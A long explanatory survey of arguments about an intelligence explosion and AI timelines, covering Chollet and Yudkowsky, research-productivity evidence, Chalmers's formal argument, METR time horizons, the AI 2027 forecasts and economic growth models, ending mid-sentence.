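François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected premise 3 in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He expected civilisation as a whole to eventually build machines more intelligent than any one person, but denied that those machines could then build better ones by themselves. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2017.

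Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. In his view, if the brain alone determined what people can do, those with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. He concluded that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, so a better artificial brain would soon meet the same limit.

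Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns at all, whereas the real world is full of them. He used coin tosses as an example. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than the fixed forecast. A person who notices that heads and tails are alternating is more general still. None of the three would work in every conceivable world, but some minds clearly handle a wider range of problems than others in this one, which is enough to answer the appeal to the theorem.

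Yudkowsky responded to the point about exceptional people by arguing that human brains are all nearly the same size and design. Nobody would infer that people can't build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee can't. Similarly, we can infer little about a machine a million times as fast from the limits of the best human minds.

His reply about surroundings is less convincing. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about Go. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for results from the physical world. A drug trial or a chip factory takes far longer to show whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge, but not that it can always gain experience so quickly.

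Chollet also argued, as his other main point, that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. His examples were robots that make better robots and armies that conquer the means to conquer more. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His best example was science, because scientists use its results to do more science. He judged that physics had nevertheless advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

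Yudkowsky largely agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single machine. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. To test the idea that brains don't limit AI research, he imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed progress might speed up fiftyfold.

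### Thorstad and the falling productivity of research

Thorstad was prepared to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines might come close to human-level intelligence. He disputed the claim that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Because such growth is so unusual, he thought its defenders needed many excellent reasons to expect it, and he found that Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied them.

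He compared research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Machine researchers might be quicker or remember more, but they too would be left with the harder discoveries.

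The most thorough evidence for this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated long-run growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity, then measured both for particular products, industries and firms. Keeping chip density doubling regularly takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. It halves about every 13 years, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*.

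These findings weaken Yudkowsky's explanation for the slowdown in science. If bureaucracy were the main cause, at least a few industries or firms should have escaped it, but Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked.

Falling research productivity would slow an explosion, but wouldn't necessarily prevent one. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Yudkowsky's speed explosion would still occur as long as each doubling took less than twice as much thought as the last. With a 15 per cent increase, his infinite series of doublings would take 4.7 years instead of 4.

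The economy as a whole gives the opposite result. If output per person grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years, while the research needed to sustain that growth rises about 6.5-fold. If machine researchers faced the same rising research requirement, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, and there would be no explosion. Both calculations generously assume that doubling what researchers produce also doubles the speed of research. Even so, the evidence on ideas leads to different conclusions depending on whether AI research resembles chip design or the average of everything people do.

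Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies even if ideas don't run out. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's guess of a fiftyfold speed-up similarly implies that about 2 per cent of the work can't go any faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and Thorstad found it implausible that all of them could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

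A bottleneck of this kind slows the machines' improvement without capping it. Suppose every generation takes at least a month because the machines have to wait for experiments or equipment. That rules out a finite-time singularity. But if each generation took exactly a month and was 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would still grow a hundredfold in just over four years. The process would stop only if the delay kept growing or the gains faded.

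Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion. Thorstad noted that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that each new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that today's kind of chip will improve for much longer. They matter less for software, and neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky thought the human brain was close to the limits of physics. Yudkowsky argued that an explosion with limits could still be dangerous, just as a supernova has a finite temperature but a fireproof suit would not protect someone from it.

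Thorstad also used the 18-fold figure against Bostrom, who had argued from Moore's law that machines become easier to improve as they get better. Bostrom had assumed that roughly constant effort doubled their capacity every 18 months. Thorstad was right that the effort had not been constant, but correcting this changes the result for chips very little. Over 21 doublings, the number of transistors on a chip of a given size grows about two-million-fold. If the effort grew only 18-fold, then resistance to improvement in Bostrom's sense, here the effort needed to add one more transistor, fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's objection works only if intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors.

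### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Thorstad believed that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubted that anyone would call the later machines 33 million times more intelligent. He cited a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved linearly at best.

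But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, and a gain of "10 per cent" means little without a specified scale. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score a hundred. So when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one measure of intelligence may disappear on a logarithmic one.

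Other critics doubt that intelligence can be measured on any single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked in a line, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. Their distinction supports Chollet's argument, because people can now do far more than their ancestors without having much better brains.

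Chalmers replied that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs an ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming. Let G(x) be how much of the ability system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. The explosion follows if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system better at G than they are, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
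- Among the systems that follow, whenever a has more of the ability than b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people build a program that is 10 per cent better at programming than they are. By the second condition, the best program it can write is at least 10 per cent better than the best people could write, and so at least 10 per cent better than itself. Every later program can do the same. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, also increase if a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in them.

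The reply shows that the argument makes sense even if general intelligence does not exist. It also makes the argument easier to test, since a researcher can measure how long a program takes to complete a piece of AI research instead of comparing minds. But the second condition is the proportionality thesis again, applied to programming. Chalmers also has to show that the other abilities improve along with programming, and he called the extent of such correlations an open question.

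### The claim that nobody has seen it happen

Another objection is that self-improvement has never taken off, despite its supposed power. El Louadi (November 2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He reported that experiments designed to produce it had levelled off after one or two cycles of modest gains. People had devised every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025, and they still chose each system's goals and the range of changes it could make to itself.

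He added that progress had become more expensive. Yearly research spending on AI rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025. Over a similar period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The rising cost is consistent with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, but the test is a poor measure of the returns on that spending. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already close to 90, so the yearly gains had to shrink however quickly the models improved.

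His broader observation about the sixty years since Good's paper is also weaker than it sounds. As Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* explains, a system benefits from redesigning itself only once it has some general intelligence to apply to the task. No machine had much before the 2020s, so most of those years did not test the theory.

Later evidence makes it harder to attribute AI progress simply to people buying more computing power, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. It reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted.

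The central claim still stands. Anthropic treats a system that can fully build its own successor as a future possibility, and Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system in 2026 that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Chalmers's premise also requires machines that can both write the code and choose which ideas to try, which are different abilities.

The dispute is over premise 3, in particular whether the proportionality thesis holds well enough between the first AI+ and superintelligence. Machines would reach superintelligence if their gains shrank by 1 per cent each generation, but would end up less than three times as capable as when they started if the gains shrank by 10 per cent. Evidence from Turing's career and half a century of drug approvals cannot distinguish between rates this close. Only measurements of AI research itself could do so, taken when machines were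 doing most of it.

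## From 2012: forecasts of when machines reach the human level

An intelligence explosion cannot start until machines can do the work of the people who build them, so predicting its date requires a timeline for human-level machines. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* examined how people had arrived at such timelines. From a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, they selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level machines, the earliest of which was made in 1950.

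More than a third of the 95 forecasts gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of another often suspected bias, that forecasters choose a date they will just live to see.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates. People still quote this finding, but AI Impacts discovered in 2016 that it came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster justified a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so a professor who argued from a model could count as a non-expert. Both men accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, those working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Those working on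 general AI may know more, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to work on it.

The clustering of dates doesn't depend on that column. But it is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because forecasts made in 2012 that looked the usual 15 to 25 years ahead give dates between 2027 and 2037, and none of those dates has arrived. Many forecasters also no longer look that far ahead, and some now give dates only a year or two away.

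### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
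|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average passed 50 per cent. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT was released.

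An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task could do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers' forecast for every occupation was 69 years later than their forecast for every task. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups can't easily explain the gap. More likely, the two questions bring different things to mind. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Someone who pictures a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not suggest.

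The dates also depend on how the question is asked. Some researchers had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others had to give the chance for a fixed number of years ahead, which produced later dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites these "huge framing effects" as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject. AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose own dates are unusually early, but the inference is fair, because people with a settled view would give roughly the same date however they were asked.

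Researchers in the surveys also assessed a version of the explosion argument, which claimed that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, a little over half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely. So many who expect human-level machines do not expect an explosion to follow.

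Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger found a similar division when they interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but not on when this would happen or what would come next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, also depend on fast progress, and 25 interviews can't separate these influences.

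In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when an AI would be better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2047. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

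Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a record, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The easier standard combines a Turing test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one includes a two-hour Turing test and requires the system to direct a robot that assembles a model car. A machine could therefore automate most office work and still fail the harder standard because no robot was good enough to do the assembly.

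### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much computing it takes to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one, which they had left out.

She put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. A person reaches adulthood in about a billion seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about 10^24 operations. Repeating all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution would take about 10^41. She gave most of the weight to several estimates between these two, which were based on how the computation needed to train a neural network grows with its size.

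Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending would rise. Her median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

As with Moravec's forecast, even a large error in the estimate changes the date fairly little. Under her assumptions about prices and algorithms, if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the date would be about twelve years later.

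Her lowest figure was too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times 10^24 operations to train and was not a human-level machine. Progress was also faster than she assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the recent rate of improvement in algorithms at threefold a year, which halves the computation needed every eight months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, later built a model that used her training estimates but let AI speed up its own development. Its original forecast was 2040. With newer figures for computing and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

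Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had begun to picture a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research instead of a wide range of jobs. In November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", a remark quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She qualified the remark with "naively", and it is not a new median.

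The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts from computing power have a surprisingly good record. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029. But those dates are still ahead, and the record looks worse if it includes Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach the human level by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

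### METR's time horizon

Once AI systems could do useful work, forecasters could extrapolate from their performance instead of from the brain. The most influential measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

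p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the system's time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If β is 1, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the system itself may take much less time.

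METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most later estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview about a year later, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

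That was a limit of the test. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs many tasks that the system fails, but few of its tasks took people longer than 16 hours, so the results of one or two long tasks could change the estimate a great deal. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

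The same update included tasks that a computer cannot mark automatically. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six leading systems on its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

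Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in a real workplace. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
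| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Roughly fitting a curve of METR's form to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are a small fraction of a working week, but the horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon on the same curves stayed close to a quarter of an hour, which fits Naam's complaint that reliable performance is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. These estimates are only suggestive, because there are just two figures for each month and the 80 per cent point lies well outside the range they cover.

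Part of the difference in level may come from whose working time is measured. In its 2025 study, METR found that hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its own software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes an outsider a working week could then take an insider two to eight hours, and OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff. The horizon can therefore be a good measure of progress but a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's work AI can take over.

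A forecaster also has to decide what horizon counts as human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, has asked whether one month would be enough or whether it should be a hundred years. Going from one month to a hundred years takes about ten doublings. The choice therefore changes the forecast date by about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, or about six years if it doubles every seven.

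### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others, is a scenario that describes an intelligence explosion month by month. In it, a fictional company automates its programming early in 2027, then its AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to play out the whole sequence.

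The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the forecast. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, and his colleagues had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely. It suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A mode can come well before a median. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, even though the explosion will probably come later. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, which exaggerated how far the team had pushed back its forecast.

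The forecasts have shifted considerably. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher would make human researchers obsolete too, so it should come later.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
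| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 delay came mostly from a better model. The AI Futures Model, which replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's horizon to estimate when AI could automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. With Lifland's middle settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained an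 error in how it filled in the years before full automation. Slower growth in computing and staff added about another year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about one more. Smaller changes accounted for the rest.

The forecast depends about as much on the assumed shape of the horizon's growth as on all of these changes combined. Kokotajlo expects each doubling to come more easily than the last, because a system that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. If he assumes ordinary exponential growth instead, his automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time, it arrives in 2030.

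The model runs thousands of simulations because nobody knows the right settings. In the middle case, if only research taste improves after full automation, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is the condition for a runaway. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

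Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly but stopped relying on the time horizon alone, because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1:

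u(t) = 1 + (u0 − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u0 is the present uplift and d is the doubling time. The forecasters took an uplift of 20 to mark an automated coder. If AI now doubles a programmer's speed, the gain (the uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings. Surveys of employees imply a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would make the wait about 15 months. Kokotajlo's more cautious figure of five months would make it 21. The calculation depends on how well programmers judge their own speed, and the forecasters thought that employees probably exaggerate it.

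### The update of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All of its contributors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7.

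They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
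| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use the same small set of measurements from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If Anthropic's pace since late 2025 proves temporary, or its employees overrate the help they get, several of the dates will be wrong together.

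February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters got the new date by keeping only the few simulations that had matched the speed-up. This method is sound if the model is right and only its settings were uncertain. But a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. Requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May as well gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues described their search for what had gone wrong as highly preliminary.

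The *AI 2027* forecasters' own grading of their scenario shows how unstable the measurements are. One assessment, discussed on Second Thoughts, put the speed-up from AI at only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted for that stage. By November, the forecasters judged the real speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly off.

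In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomed the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below one half. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems would master every other profession, where they may have to collect data that doesn't yet exist. This is the better objection because it would hold even if every figure in METR's report were right.

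### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered another milestone in May 2026, when he considered an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported his estimates as about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Here is his forecast beside the others:

| Forecast | What it dates | Made | Median |
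|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |
| Cotra | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2020 | 2050 |
| Cotra | The same, pictured as automated AI research | 2022 | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90% of professionals in non-physical work, if before 2100 | spring 2026 | 2050 |
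| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | spring 2026 | 2047 |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor alone | May 2026 | during 2028 |
| Metaculus | Four tests, none needing a robot | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | Harder tests, including a robot | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete | November 2026 | 2027 |

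The medians run from 2027 to 2116, but the two extremes describe different events and come from forecasts made three years apart. Comparing dates that similar people gave at the same time isolates the effect of the definition better. Changing the definition moves the date by 69 years in the AI Impacts survey and by four years on Metaculus. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that the machines arrive before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so its answers imply only a 40 per cent chance that such machines will exist by 2050.

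People who agree on the definition and the test scores can still disagree about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that one person may forecast a late date because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and another because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level machines. New scores could change the first person's mind but not the second's. The METR and OpenAI results on judgement and everyday research matter more for that dispute than another rise in the time horizon.

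The choice of definition matters less to forecasters who expect a fast take-off. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher would quickly produce an AI that can do all white-collar work, so in their view the two milestones may fall within the same year. A forecaster who shares Tadepalli's doubts could accept their date for the AI researcher and still think 2050 is reasonable for white-collar work.

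## From 2017: tests for a singularity in world economic growth

Knowing when human-level machines will arrive would not settle how they would affect the economy. Several standard economic theories allow growth to accelerate without limit, but for decades economists treated this as a curiosity. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, called on economists to study the economics of transformative AI, according to Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026). All four signed the statement.

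### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

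Kremer's other assumption comes from Malthus. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each of them richer, so population kept pace with technology. Together the assumptions give

dP/dt = cP²

where P is population and c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from a million years ago to 1990. Growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each extra billion people, and the result barely changed when he dropped the estimates from before 200 BC, which come from archaeology and anthropology. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions, which had more people to begin with, developed technology faster. This comparison doesn't depend on fitting a curve, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed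 in climate, crops and animals.

The model also explains why hyperbolic growth ended. Population can't grow arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually improved faster than population grew, and incomes rose. Higher income means more surviving children in poor societies, but in rich ones parents have fewer children because their time becomes more valuable and education costs more. Population growth therefore peaks and falls without famine or shortage.

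Future growth depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If they do, a fixed number of researchers makes ever slower progress, and steady growth requires a growing population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that such models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880. The same models predict faster-than-exponential growth if extra output goes into making extra researchers. People no longer have more children as they get richer, but a company that can build artificial researchers could spend its profits on building more, as Scott Alexander suggested in 2019. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied this reasoning to world output and defined "explosive" growth as more than 30 per cent a year.

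### When output becomes infinite

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out how much machines would have to do for a singularity in economic growth to happen. They distinguished two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Suppose first that machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a steady rate g. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital and A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. If s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, output grows at a rate of

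g + sA − δ

This is a Type I explosion, and it can be very slow. With g at 1 per cent, s at a quarter, δ at 5 per cent and A at one-third, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. A takes 70 years to double, and growth is then 12.7 per cent a year.

The explosion is more violent if machines do the research. New ideas then appear at a rate of

dA/dt = K·A^φ

where A now stands for the stock of ideas, and φ measures how far existing ideas help people or machines to find new ones. Even if people still make the goods, output becomes infinite in finite time as long as φ is above zero. If φ is below zero, because the easy ideas have gone, growth slows down instead.

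Machines might not even have to do everything. Let a be the share of production tasks that they do and b the share of research tasks. If a 1 per cent increase in ideas raises output by 1 per cent, a Type II explosion follows when

b / [(1 − a)(1 − φ)] > 1

Jones has since noted an error in the published proof and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in the American economy implies that 1 − φ is about 3.1. If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share would have to pass about 76 per cent for a singularity to occur. Capital earns roughly a third of income today, which in this model means machines already do about a third of the tasks.

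The condition also shows why Thorstad's point about harder discoveries is weaker for a whole economy than for a single laboratory. As the value of a approaches 1, the left-hand side grows without limit, no matter how hard ideas are to find, so an economy that needs no human workers can build researchers faster than it runs out of easy ideas.

### The tasks that resist automation

That result relies on the generous assumption that enough of a plentiful input can always make up for a scarce one. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and people spend the savings on things that are still expensive. Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

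Suppose people do every task in an economy, and machines then make 90 per cent of those tasks free. The workers all move to the other 10 per cent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers and producers can replace the scarce tasks with free ones. If the elasticity is ε and the share of tasks that people still do is u, the largest possible increase is

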